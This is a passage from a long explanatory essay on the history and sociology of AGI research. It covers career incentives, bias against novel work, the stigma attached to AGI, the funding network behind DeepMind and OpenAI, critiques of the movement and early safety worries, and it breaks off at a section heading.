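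Researchers also have to decide how to combine scores for different abilities. Suppose one system scores 50% on each of ten abilities, and another scores 100% on five and nothing on the rest. Both average 50%. But if most tasks require all ten abilities, the first system can do some of them, though badly, and the second can do none. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 58% on a simple average of ten cognitive abilities, but only 24% if weak abilities count for more. To choose between the two figures, researchers need to know how much the abilities depend on one another, which a design theory would specify.

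*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing tests still don't cover all of human cognition and lack good comparisons with people. It proposes a new list of abilities to test.

Funders who can't measure progress have to rely on trust. DARPA kept funding its office assistant, which was tested every year, but cancelled BICA before it reached its tests. The tests may not have been the reason, but an official defending a budget would rather have a test result than a promising design.

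### Four results in six years

An invented example shows how much slow and uncertain results can matter to a career. A researcher has six years to produce four publishable results, and loses the job otherwise. The researcher can try one project a year. A project on a narrow problem has an 80% chance of giving a result, and a year of direct work on AGI has a 30% chance. If the years are independent, the chance of at least four results is:

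P = Σ(*k* = 4 to 6) C(6, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(6−*k*)

Here *p* is the chance of a result each year, and C(6, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the six years produce a result. For narrow problems, the chances of exactly four, five and six results are about 25%, 39% and 26%, or 90% in total. For direct work they are about 6%, 1% and 0.1%, or 7% in total.

A researcher who counts losing the job as worth nothing should therefore choose direct work only if success at it is worth nearly 13 times as much as success on narrow problems. Most of this is due to the deadline. On average, the narrow researcher gets 4.8 results in six years and the direct one 1.8, which is a difference of less than three times. Changing the rules makes direct work much safer:

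| Requirement | Narrow problems | Direct work |
|---|---|---|
| Four results in six years | 90% | 7% |
| Four results in 12 years | Over 99% | 51% |
| One result in six years | Over 99% | 88% |

Researchers can also mix narrow and direct work. Someone who spends five years on narrow problems and one year on direct work still has an 80% chance of four results. This may be one reason some AGI projects were hobbies or sidelines.

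The 7% figure depends heavily on treating the years as independent. If all six years of direct work rest on one idea, they may succeed or fail together, and the chance of four results could be as high as 30%. Direct work would then have to be worth three times as much, rather than 13 times. Researchers can also publish a design without showing that it works, as many did at the AGI conferences, though hiring committees may give such papers less weight.

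Professors with tenure no longer have this deadline, yet universities had only 21 of the 70 known AGI projects in 2017, which suggests that the deadline is not the only obstacle. Tenure doesn't protect the students and postdoctoral researchers who do most of the work and will soon be looking for jobs. A tenured professor also still needs grants to pay them.

### Evidence from other sciences

Several large studies have examined how scientists choose problems and what happens to those who take risks. None covered AGI research, and most of their data comes from biology and medicine.

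*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) used about 6.5 million biomedical abstracts to map which chemicals researchers had studied together. In articles published from 1983 to 2008, 85.8% of the links between chemicals repeated known ones, 12.4% connected two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved a chemical new to the literature. These shares hardly changed over the period, although the number of untried links grew from 22 times the number of known ones to 188 times. Many untried links are surely not worth trying, but researchers don't seem to have responded much to the new opportunities.

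Risky papers did get more citations. Papers that only repeated known links received 8.38 on average, those with a new link 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. Trying a new chemical therefore maximizes expected citations only if the project is at least 65% as likely to succeed as a conservative one (8.38 / 12.90). Foster and colleagues thought the chance was probably lower, but they couldn't check, because failed projects don't produce abstracts. In the invented career above, direct work succeeds 37.5% as often as narrow work, so its results would need about 2.7 times as many citations to make up for this, even without a deadline. Papers on new chemicals received only about 1.5 times as many as papers that repeated known links.

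Scientists still took more risks than citations alone would justify. The winners of 137 scientific prizes had made unusually many new links and introduced unusually many new chemicals, so Foster and colleagues suggest that some researchers take risks in the hope of extraordinary recognition. AGI would be an obvious choice for such people, which could explain why a few researchers worked on it despite the poor odds.

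The rewards for unusual work also tend to come late. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) examined 661,643 articles published in 2001 across all fields. (This is Jian Wang, not Pei Wang, who designed NARS.) They counted an article as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier article had cited together, giving more weight to pairs from distant subjects. About 89% of articles had no such pair. The most novel 1% in each field had 57% higher odds than ordinary articles of being among the most cited 1% after 15 years. They also had 15% higher odds of being in the bottom tenth by citations rather than the middle.

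In the first few years, however, the most novel articles were less likely than ordinary ones to be highly cited. Within their own field this disadvantage lasted seven years, longer than the six-year deadline in the example. The novel articles also appeared in journals with impact factors 17% lower than those of the journals that published comparable articles, and most of their eventual success came from citations in other fields. A committee of specialists judging the researchers after six years would have missed much of the benefit. But an unusual pair of references is a rough sign of novelty, since an ambitious paper on AGI might cite only ordinary AI journals.

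Reviewers may also mark down very novel proposals. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment within a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 expert evaluators, who scored them out of ten without knowing who had written them. The team measured a proposal's novelty by how many pairs of its keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature.

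The most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, after adjustments for topic, the applicant's record and other characteristics. This figure is based on the 689 scores with enough information to make the adjustments. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the drop, while a little novelty raised scores. Scoring like this would favour a researcher who improves a known method over one who proposes a new kind of mind.

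This result calls for caution. The team assigned evaluators at random but couldn't do the same with novelty, so it couldn't rule out that very novel proposals really were worse on average. Without any adjustments, the drop was only 0.25 points, which could easily be due to chance. Evaluators also scored proposals close to their own expertise about a point lower, so an AGI proposal that is nobody's speciality might regain some of the points it loses for being novel.

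Machine-learning reviewers seem to like novelty. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) includes data on papers submitted in 2022 and 2023 to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The conference accepted 88 of 100 papers that reviewers had scored high for technical novelty and rejected 99 of 100 that they had scored low. But reviewers who like a paper for other reasons may also call it novel, and a new method for training a network departs much less from existing work than a new theory of intelligence does. These figures are compatible with the medical results if reviewers prefer new ideas that they already know how to judge.

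Giving scientists more time seems to help. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished ones who relied on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Hughes institute supports people rather than specific projects, tolerates early failure and usually renews its five-year appointments at least once. The NIH has shorter review cycles and expects applicants to say in advance what they will deliver. The Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison predicted, and 96% more papers that ranked in the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work. The increase in both highly cited and poorly cited papers suggests that they were taking more risks.

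The comparison can't fully separate the effect of the funding from the institute's skill in choosing people, and its scientists also had generous budgets. Still, given the table above, the pattern is what we would expect from a longer deadline. The few large AI projects that kept a general aim, such as Cyc and Soar, also had unusually patient backers.

### The narrow AI trap

Voss and Jovanović blame incentives throughout the field for slow progress towards AGI. Academics need to publish, so they work on what they can publish. Companies need impressive demonstrations to raise money. Most researchers try to beat existing benchmarks instead of asking whether the benchmarks measure the right thing, because it is easier to work on something they know how to improve. Wealthy people who say they want to help humanity often back the latest fad.

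Voss and Jovanović also describe a "narrow AI trap" that can catch even people with a good theory, enough money and the right goal. People want to show fast progress, and the quickest way to get a program to do something is usually for a programmer to work out the solution and build it in. The program then does better because of the programmer's intelligence rather than its own.

Suppose a team is building a general system that learns to answer customers' phone calls, and it handles 70% of them correctly. The client wants 80% by next month. The programmers could improve how the system learns from conversations, which might take a year and might not work. Or they could write answers by hand for the 20 questions it most often gets wrong. Writing the answers is the sensible choice every month, but after a few years of such choices the team has a good phone system and has made little progress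 on learning.

Voss experienced this as the head of Adaptive AI, a company that automated phone services. He told Faggella in *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?* that hardcoding human knowledge is always quicker and cheaper, and that there are "tremendous commercial pressures to make your AI narrow". His solution was to keep the phone business narrow and use its income to fund a separate research company. This is good evidence that the pressure exists, since he had spent years studying general intelligence and still found it hard to resist.

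Voss has less reason to be impartial about the rest of the field. He works at AIGO.ai and promotes his rival architecture in the paper. If other approaches are popular because of incentives and bad benchmarks, the poor results of cognitive architectures are weaker evidence against those architectures. Voss and Jovanović also assert that early AGI systems will "by definition" do very poorly on existing benchmarks, including professional admission tests. In the same year, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 performed at human level on various professional and academic exams. Voss and Jovanović don't regard such models as early AGI, but anyone who does will reject their claim.

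### Fields that grew without a theory

A missing theory isn't enough to keep researchers away, since deep learning grew quickly without one. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in ImageNet, the main competition for recognising objects in photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with 26% for the next best entry. Nobody could fully explain why such a large network learned general patterns instead of just memorising its training pictures. In 2017 the Google researcher Ali Rahimi, accepting a prize at the largest machine-learning conference, compared the field to alchemy. By then it was attracting researchers faster than almost any other part of computer science.

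Deep learning lacked a theory, but it had shared tests like those in speech recognition. A student could change one part of a network, retrain it and find out within days whether the error rate had fallen. Medicine has often relied on results without a theory too. When Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, patients could tell whether their headaches had gone, though John Vane didn't work out the main way it acts until 1971.

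Physicists have no experiment that can confirm string theory, an attempt to unify the forces of physics. But its mathematics gives students well-defined problems, and it has attracted many researchers for decades. It seems a field can grow with either a shared theory or a shared measure of success, but direct work on AGI had neither for most of its history.

Neural networks had good tests long before 2012, including the standard sets of handwritten digits, and did well on some of them. Most AI researchers still preferred other methods during the 2000s. So a good test helps attract researchers only if the work also scores clearly better than its rivals, which unfinished general systems rarely did.

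### Is the theory missing because so few people looked for it?

AI might lack a design theory at least partly because so few people tried to find one, rather than the other way around. If each researcher had a one in 10,000 chance per year of discovering a workable theory, a field of 100 people would take about a century on average to find one, while a field of 10,000 would take about a year.

The early history suggests that the lack of progress came before the lack of researchers. In the 1950s and 1960s, prominent researchers pursued general intelligence with government money, and people left only after general methods had disappointed them. Deep learning is also some evidence that more researchers alone would not have been enough. Tens of thousands of researchers have worked on it since 2012 without producing an agreed theory of how to build a general intelligence, though most of them weren't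 looking for one.

Once the AGI field was small, however, its size probably did make a theory harder to find. Apart from the four largest projects, the 68 in the 2020 survey had roughly 6 to 14 people each, and many pursued their own designs. Teams of that size could write a first version of an architecture, but they could seldom build all its parts well enough to learn whether the design was wrong or only unfinished.

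## How did a bad reputation decide who entered the field?

Many researchers didn't admire direct work on AGI, which made it an even harder choice than its slow and uncertain results already did. Someone who openly tried to build a thinking machine risked looking foolish, whatever the results. A doctoral student who wanted a university job had a lot to lose if professors thought the subject was for cranks, while a person with private money and no academic career had very little to lose. So AGI's reputation affected which people worked on it as well as how many.

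### What people remember

Shane Legg said in *DeepMind: The Podcast* (2022) that AGI had been "lunatic fringe" ten to twelve years earlier, around when he co-founded DeepMind. Other researchers rolled their eyes and walked away from him several times, and some of them later applied for jobs at his company.

Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s people took anyone who hoped to build a thinking machine for "a nutcase". Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has recalled that when it announced its plans in 2015, an eminent scientist at a large company privately told reporters that it was ridiculous to talk about AGI. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, said in a 2023 interview with MIT Technology Review, *Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, on his hopes and fears*, that AGI stopped being "a dirty word" in machine learning after ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

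Nils Nilsson heard milder remarks from mainstream researchers. In his history of the field, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010), he writes that concern for "respectability" had "a stultifying effect" on some AI researchers. They told him that people used to criticise AI as showy and that it shouldn't risk its good name now that it had made solid progress. He thought this had led them to focus on tools that help people think rather than on machines with human-level intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom quoted the passage in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the extract on the programmer Ciro Santilli's website, Bostrom added that Minsky, McCarthy and Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory for many years, had made similar complaints.

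Most of this testimony was recalled later, and much of it comes from people who went on to succeed. Early ridicule makes a better story for the founder of a famous company. People who left the field because of ridicule, or never entered it, rarely give interviews about it, so nobody knows how many there were. It is also hard to tell whether listeners despised the goal or just doubted the speaker's plan for reaching it.

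Nilsson is a better source in some ways, because he reported what colleagues were saying at the time and had no AGI company to promote. He was not neutral, however, having argued since 1995 that AI should put more effort into general systems. Legg made a similar point in 2011, when he said the main obstacle to reducing the risks of AI was cultural rather than financial. He expected serious study of those risks to stay on the fringe until people began to expect human-level AI within their lifetimes.

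The stigma was uneven. A president of AAAI publicly asked whether AI was defeating its own purpose by splitting up, DARPA paid for the first phase of BICA, and Newell and Minsky remained among the most respected people in the field. Senior researchers could apparently pursue ambitions that might have hurt a junior researcher.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, is hard to classify as a supporter or a critic of AGI. He told a reporter that the idea was "loony", but in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a letter in his newsletter, he calls building AGI one of the grandest challenges of our time. He also mentions that he co-organised a workshop on human-level AI at NeurIPS in the mid-2000s, nearly 17 years before the letter.

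Ng writes in his letter that hype made many respectable scientists reluctant to discuss AGI. The hype arose about a decade earlier, when entrepreneurs were arguing that a company with even a 1% chance of building AGI could be very valuable. Ng compares this to cold fusion, where hopes of cheap electricity failed so often that for a time even responsible scientists risked their reputations by talking about it.

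If Ng is right, some of the people who were met with eye-rolling around 2010 may have helped cause it. He doesn't name any companies, so he may not have meant DeepMind. His own case shows that a researcher can want AGI and still be embarrassed by much of what people say about it, so dismissive remarks are weak evidence of how many researchers rejected the goal.

### Stigma or honest doubt?

A researcher who avoided AGI because working on it would look bad made the same choice as one who thought it was hopeless. Surveys can help separate the two motives, because someone who wouldn't risk giving a talk about AGI may still fill in a questionnaire. If many researchers expected AGI within a few decades, doubts that it was possible can't fully explain why they kept away.

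In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and another philosopher, Vincent Müller, asked four groups when they expected "high-level machine intelligence", a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they thought the chance of such a machine existing would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, assuming science continued without major disruption. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* reports the median answers.

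| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Attendees of AGI conferences in Oxford | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI society | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

The most-cited authors evidently didn't think the idea was lunacy, since they gave it an even chance by 2050, only ten years later than the people at the AGI conferences did. But 71 of the 100 didn't reply, and people who thought the subject was silly were probably less likely to answer. Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part, telling Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time.

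An earlier poll, taken in 2006 at a conference for the 50th anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, found much more doubt. The organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said in more than 50 years and another 41% said never. This was a harder standard, since a machine could do most jobs without simulating every aspect of intelligence. The difference is still large, though, and suggests that many people sincerely thought the original goal was out of reach.

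A researcher could also expect AGI by 2050 and have an honest reason to work on something else. When Müller and Bostrom asked which kinds of research would contribute most, slightly less than half of the respondents chose cognitive science, the most popular answer. A researcher who expected AGI but couldn't tell which approach would work might reasonably wait.

A few critics openly rejected the goal for reasons that did not depend on its bad reputation. Nilsson describes Pat Hayes and Ken Ford's case against pursuing human-level AI. They argued that programs already outperformed people in many areas, and that aeroplanes fly without imitating birds. They also wrote that there is "no shortage of humans" and that people already know how to make more. Nilsson replied that employers would always want machines that cost less than workers, and that scientists would keep building models of the brain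 to understand it.

The surveys make it unlikely that honest doubt explains all of the avoidance, at least among the prominent researchers who replied, but they don't show how much of it was due to stigma.

### The eight objections

Wang and Goertzel answered eight common objections in the opening chapter of the 2006 workshop's proceedings, published in 2007. Wang lists them as follows:

1. AGI is impossible.
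2. There is no such thing as general intelligence.
3. General-purpose systems are not as good as special-purpose ones.
4. Current AI already includes AGI.
5. It is too early to work on AGI.
6. AGI is nothing but hype.
7. AGI research is not fruitful.
8. AGI is dangerous.

Several of these are ordinary scientific doubts. For example, a special-purpose chess program will probably beat a general system at chess. Wang and Goertzel could accept that, because they claimed only that a general system has the potential to solve a problem in any domain, given the right experience. Such a system is most useful for problems nobody has foreseen, since nobody will have written a special program for them.

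In 2007, supporters of AGI research could not easily answer the complaint that it wasn't fruitful, because no project had produced a general system. They could only reply that few people had worked on it for long with much money.

People who accuse researchers of hype are partly questioning their honesty. Researchers can answer the claim that a method won't work by getting it to work. But if colleagues already suspect hype, a more ambitious project may only confirm their suspicions.

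Some of the objections contradict each other, presumably because they came from different critics. If AGI is impossible, it can't be dangerous, and mainstream AI can't already include it. An AGI researcher applying for a grant might meet any of these objections, and a good answer to one reviewer would not help with the next.

### Where the reputation came from

The bad reputation came partly from failed promises. The founders' predictions and the AI winters made researchers distrust big claims. Nilsson recalls that during the winter of the late 1980s people made fewer brave predictions, and researchers became satisfied with adding "bits of intelligence here and there" to larger systems. Many people who entered AI in the 1990s therefore had supervisors who had seen funding disappear. The memory still had influence in 2013, when the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun wrote that hype had killed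 AI four times in five decades.

AI researchers also had to defend their whole field against other computer scientists. According to Nilsson, many of them regarded AI as a "fringe activity" that included charlatans. In 1981, he asked several leading figures for their opinions of the field. Edsger Dijkstra called it "typically medieval thinking" to compare people to symbol-manipulating machines. The engineer John Pierce claimed to have invented the slogan "Artificial intelligence is real stupidity". Donald Knuth was kinder. He was intrigued that AI could do most things that require thinking but few of the things people and animals do without thinking.

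In 1983, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary-work" for scientists' efforts to distinguish their field from supposedly unscientific neighbours, often to protect its authority and funding. AI researchers had a strong reason to do this, because if outsiders suspected the field of charlatanism, its members could look more respectable by distancing themselves from whoever made the boldest claims.

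LeCun draws such a boundary in a remark quoted in McKinsey's *An executive primer on artificial general intelligence*. He describes "a thin domain of research" that aims for human-level intelligence but is grounded enough in science and engineering to produce real progress. McKinsey tells business leaders that identifying the researchers in this domain is critical, so the boundary could affect which researchers they fund. LeCun may well be right that some ambitious research is better grounded than the rest. Gieryn's idea helps explain why scientists draw such boundaries, but it doesn't show that they draw them in the wrong place.

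Reputation can be a poor guide to which work will succeed. When Nilsson interviewed at the Stanford Research Institute in 1961, a researcher there warned him that work on neural networks was "premature" and could damage his reputation. He joined the institute's learning-machines group anyway. The warning was about a technique, not general intelligence, but large neural networks now underlie the models that some people call AGI.

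Some researchers could study a whole mind under a label that posed less risk to their reputations. Newell and Simon mostly presented their rule-based model of thought as a contribution to the science of human cognition rather than a proposal for AI systems. Psychologists who used ACT-R could likewise say they were explaining how people think, a goal they didn't have to justify.

The AGI community had more trouble because it was associated with transhumanism, a movement that hopes to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. Many transhumanists expected a "singularity", a point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted one for 2045, and Nilsson notes that the idea "has provoked much derision". Nilsson's history, which is more than 600 pages long, introduces Goertzel's AGI organisation near the end, directly after Kurzweil.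 Nilsson was a sympathetic historian, and less sympathetic colleagues probably also grouped the two together.

Some researchers also kept their interest in AGI private, as became clear at the 2006 workshop. A young researcher who never heard respected colleagues mention the subject would naturally assume they disapproved of it, and would keep quiet too. Everyone could then overestimate how much disapproval there was.

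### How a taboo can persist and then end

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much a group's behavior can depend on one person. His main example was a riot, but his model applies equally well to research. Suppose 100 researchers would all like to work openly on AGI, but each waits until a certain number of others are doing so. This number is the researcher's threshold.

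One researcher has a threshold of 0, another has 1, and so on up to 99. The researcher with a threshold of 0 starts alone. That is enough for the one with a threshold of 1 to join, and those two are enough for the one with a threshold of 2. Eventually all 100 join.

If the researcher with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first researcher would still start, but no one would follow, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two others to go first. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, so a survey of attitudes would hardly distinguish the two groups. But anyone who observed only their behaviour would think that the first group loved AGI and the second despised it.

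The taboo can end just as easily. If a donor offers one of the two waiting researchers enough money to start anyway, two people will be working openly. The other waiting researcher then joins, followed by the one with a threshold of 3, and so on until all 98 others have joined.

Real thresholds wouldn't form such a neat sequence, but Granovetter found similar jumps with a bell-shaped distribution. Among 100 people with an average threshold of 25, about four join if the standard deviation is 12, but nearly all join if it is 13. The wider spread means that slightly more people are willing to start early.

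The model is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the thresholds of AI researchers. It counts every participant equally, although one Turing Award winner might reassure a nervous student more than 50 hobbyists would. It also leaves out technical results, and somebody who rolled their eyes in 2010 and later applied to DeepMind may have been impressed by its programs rather than by the number of other applicants. The real change was also more gradual than in the example. Legg said in *DeepMind: The Podcast* that fewer people rolled their eyes every year. The model is most useful for showing that a long silence doesn't prove there was little interest.

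### Who stayed

A bad reputation also changes the mix of people in a field. Suppose that 1,000 academics and 100 outsiders want to work on AGI, and that fear for their reputations keeps away 95% of the academics but only 20% of the outsiders. That leaves 50 academics and 80 outsiders, so outsiders go from 9% of the people interested to 62% of the people doing the work. Academics who then look at the field will see mostly amateurs and conclude that it deserves its reputation.

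These numbers are invented, but many early AGI researchers did have unusual careers. Goertzel left academia to start a company. Voss had built up a software business before studying intelligence. Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer, founded a neuroscience institute and then the company that developed Hierarchical Temporal Memory. Hassabis had designed video games before doing a doctorate in neuroscience. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence at 20, had not attended high school.

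The stigma evidently didn't stop Wang, Hutter and Laird, who all had ordinary university posts. But they worked on theories and architectures that a small academic group could afford. People who wanted to build a large system usually needed private money, whatever their reputation.

Yudkowsky had a low opinion of many people in the field. In a 2008 essay, *Above-Average AI Scientists*, he described meeting the head of a funded AGI project at a major corporation. The man had better academic credentials than Yudkowsky, many more years of experience and plenty of computing power. Over lunch, Yudkowsky learned that he was a creationist. Yudkowsky concluded that people could start their own AGI projects without passing any test.

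One lunch is limited evidence about a whole field, and someone who is wrong about evolution can still be right about software. Yudkowsky also had his own approach to promote and thought that most AGI projects were careless. But he was probably right that the field was easy to enter. In an established field, examiners and grant committees reject a lot of weak work before anyone else sees it. AGI had few such checks, which let in poor projects along with some good ones that a committee might have refused.

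Ridicule is also likely to drive out people with a mild interest in AGI sooner than people who think it will be the most important event in history. The second group was therefore overrepresented among those who stayed, which helps explain the community's ambition and unusual beliefs.

### From Webmind to OpenAI

These people were so few that many of them knew each other. Goertzel co-founded Webmind, a New York company that tried to build a thinking machine in the late 1990s, and employed Legg and Pennachin there. The company closed in 2001. Goertzel and Pennachin then edited the book whose title Legg suggested.

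Legg went on to study under Hutter in Switzerland. His thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute. According to TIME, he met Hassabis in 2009 while working at University College London, and they founded DeepMind with Suleyman the next year. In 2019 Legg recruited Hutter to DeepMind.

The Singularity Institute connected these researchers to wealthy people. Yudkowsky and two entrepreneurs had founded it in 2000, and Goertzel was its director of research for a time. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became one of the institute's main donors and helped start its annual conference, the Singularity Summit.

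Before starting DeepMind, Legg suggested that the institute work like a venture capital company for AGI. It would support several promising teams, drop those that made no progress, and develop ideas about safety in the meantime. The institute did not do this, but some of its supporters later did roughly the same thing. Hassabis and Legg spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, where they met Thiel, whose investment firm became DeepMind's first major backer. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also gave money to the institute, invested in DeepMind too, as did Elon Musk.

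Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Musk worried about one company controlling artificial general intelligence, and in 2015 he, Altman, Sutskever and others founded OpenAI. Thiel was among those who pledged money. Tallinn later led the first large funding round for Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021.

A network that many academics considered disreputable helped to start all three of today's best-known AGI laboratories. It is hard to say how much difference it made. DeepMind might have found another investor, and none of the three would have become important without good technical results. But before 2010 few ordinary investors were looking for an AGI company, and Thiel had already spent several years among people who took the idea seriously.

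### Critics of the movement

Once these companies became powerful, the community's unusual beliefs attracted a different sort of criticism. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the race to build AGI comes largely from a group of related ideologies. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Globaia's short guide to these ideologies names Goertzel as a leading figure in modern cosmism and quotes his 2010 prediction that people will develop "spacetime engineering and scientific 'future magic'" beyond anything we can now imagine.

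Gebru and Torres trace these ideologies back to twentieth-century eugenics, partly through the biologist Julian Huxley, who promoted both eugenics and transhumanism. They also point to the people and donors that the movements share. They argue that engineers cannot properly test the safety of a system meant to do everything, because engineers test a product against a defined use. They recommend building systems with a limited, well-specified purpose instead.

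In 2023, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh called an earlier version of the argument a conspiracy theory and pointed out that transhumanism has a long left-wing tradition. The writer Ozy Brennan argued in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024) that the acronym combines groups that differ greatly and often criticise one another.

The history of Webmind, the Singularity Institute and DeepMind supports Gebru and Torres's claim that people and money moved between these circles, but it doesn't show that everyone in them believed the same things. Their argument about eugenics has another weakness, because an idea with bad origins can still be correct. The ideology also doesn't account for all direct work on AGI. Newell, Laird and Wang had scientific reasons to study general intelligence, as did the founders of AI long before most of these movements existed. The argument about testing is stronger because it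 doesn't depend on what anybody believes. It resembles the complaint that AGI lacks a precise specification, though engineers can still test a general system on each use they intend to allow.

In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Heaven (2025) compares belief in AGI to belief in a conspiracy. Heaven sees it as involving magical thinking, a search for hidden truths and a desire for transcendence. Heaven argues that the myth takes money and talent away from real problems, distorts the actual risks of technology, and benefits powerful companies and their leaders.

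The comparison with conspiracy theories has some force. People have repeatedly postponed the date of AGI since the 1960s, and because definitions vary, a believer can nearly always explain away a failed prediction. But conspiracy theories usually claim that a group is secretly controlling events, whereas the labs advertise what they are trying to do. Claims about AGI have also become easier to check, because part of the argument is now about what an existing system can do. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, it said that AGI might have arrived or become imminent, and people can try the model. Goertzel has tried it and told Musser that it speeds up work he could have done himself but still lacks a creative spark.

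### Why the same circles feared AGI

People who wanted to build AGI were also among the first to warn that it could cause a catastrophe. Both attitudes follow from believing that AGI is possible and would be very powerful. The physician Lewis Thomas, whom Nilsson quotes, called artificial intelligence "an absolutely hideous prospect" and said he would spend all his days in protest if he thought it was really coming. He evidently didn't think so, and researchers who did had more reason to worry.

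In 2011, Legg gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 and called AI his number one risk for the century, slightly ahead of an engineered disease. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. Yudkowsky at first wanted to bring about superhuman AI as soon as possible, but he changed his mind in the early 2000s, when he decided that such a machine would not automatically share human values.

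Surveys of AGI projects in 2017 and 2020 found that most did nothing about safety. This is partly because the people who worried about catastrophe were mainly donors, writers and the founders of a few companies, rather than the academics who ran many of the smaller projects. A professor struggling to get an architecture to learn simple tasks may see little need to restrain it. Wang reports that most AGI researchers think their work will benefit humanity, and argues that faster research is the way to solve the remaining safety problems. DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the largest projects, had safety teams, so counting projects instead of people makes concern look rarer than it was.

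In 2011 an interviewer asked Legg whether researchers should find out how to make AI safe before building it. He called this a chicken-and-egg problem. People didn't agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, so he expected any abstract analysis of its safety to be "very shaky". Researchers who accepted this argument had a reason to build first, even if they worried about safety.

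AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* claims that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. It cites Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent modern deep learning and left Google in 2023 to speak about its dangers. Yudkowsky is a better example, because Hinton did most of that work decades before he became worried. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had probably done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, because he got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind get funding, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a critic, and "more than anyone" is hard to believe of someone who built none of the systems, but the funding history supports the rest of the claim. Later that year, Yudkowsky called for governments to shut down the training of large models, and Sutskever told MIT Technology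 Review that his new priority was to stop a superintelligence from going rogue.

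## How did general intelligence become a mainstream goal without an agreed theory?

In 2010, a researcher who wanted to build a general intelligence had almost nowhere to do it, no method that worked across many subjects, and no good way to show that a half-built system was progressing toward that goal. By 2026 these obstacles were mostly gone, although researchers still had no agreed theory of how to build one. DeepMind and OpenAI offered jobs and funding that didn't depend on quick results. Deep learning turned out to work in one domain after another, and scaling laws gave researchers who used it a way to measure partial progress.

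### Patient money and a respectable employer

DeepMind's founders had no product to sell. Hassabis used to summarise their plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. They started with video games because games have scores and a program can easily play millions of rounds. Google bought the company in 2014 for a reported £400 million, and the founders stayed in London and kept their original aim. DeepMind lost about £470 million in 2018, and Google's parent company later wrote off £1.1 billion it had lent DeepMind. By comparison, the second phase of DARPA's BICA programme, which never went ahead, would have cost at most $100 million.

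DeepMind also let academics work towards AGI without giving up a scientific career. It hired them from universities and encouraged them to publish, and its programs for Atari games and Go both made the cover of *Nature*. After five years there, a researcher could return to a university with a strong publication record.

The stigma didn't disappear at once. Legg told TIME that he used to bring up AGI and its risks in job interviews to see how people reacted, since "a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers". He wanted colleagues who were comfortable thinking well beyond the state of the art. So DeepMind was partly selecting people who didn't mind the subject's reputation, but it was also making that reputation much less harmful to them.

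OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges and a promise to share its research. It paid well from the start. Sutskever earned $1.9 million in 2016, according to its tax filings. But its staff had no settled view of how to build AGI. They taught a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, trained a team of programs to play the video game Dota 2, and had a small group working on models that predict text.

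Donors eventually gave only about $130 million of the $1 billion pledged, and OpenAI's leaders decided they would need far more than that for computing. In 2019 they set up a company that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Altman told an audience that year that he had no idea how OpenAI would make money, and that the plan was to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how.

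After 2019 OpenAI's funders were less willing to wait, since Microsoft wanted something it could use. That pressure could have pushed the company into narrow work, as it had with Voss's phone business. But a language model that could handle almost any request was the easiest thing to sell. OpenAI started charging for access to GPT-3 in 2020 and released ChatGPT in 2022. Customers paid more for models that could do more things, so a team could earn money by making its system more general, perhaps for the first time.

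### One method for many subjects

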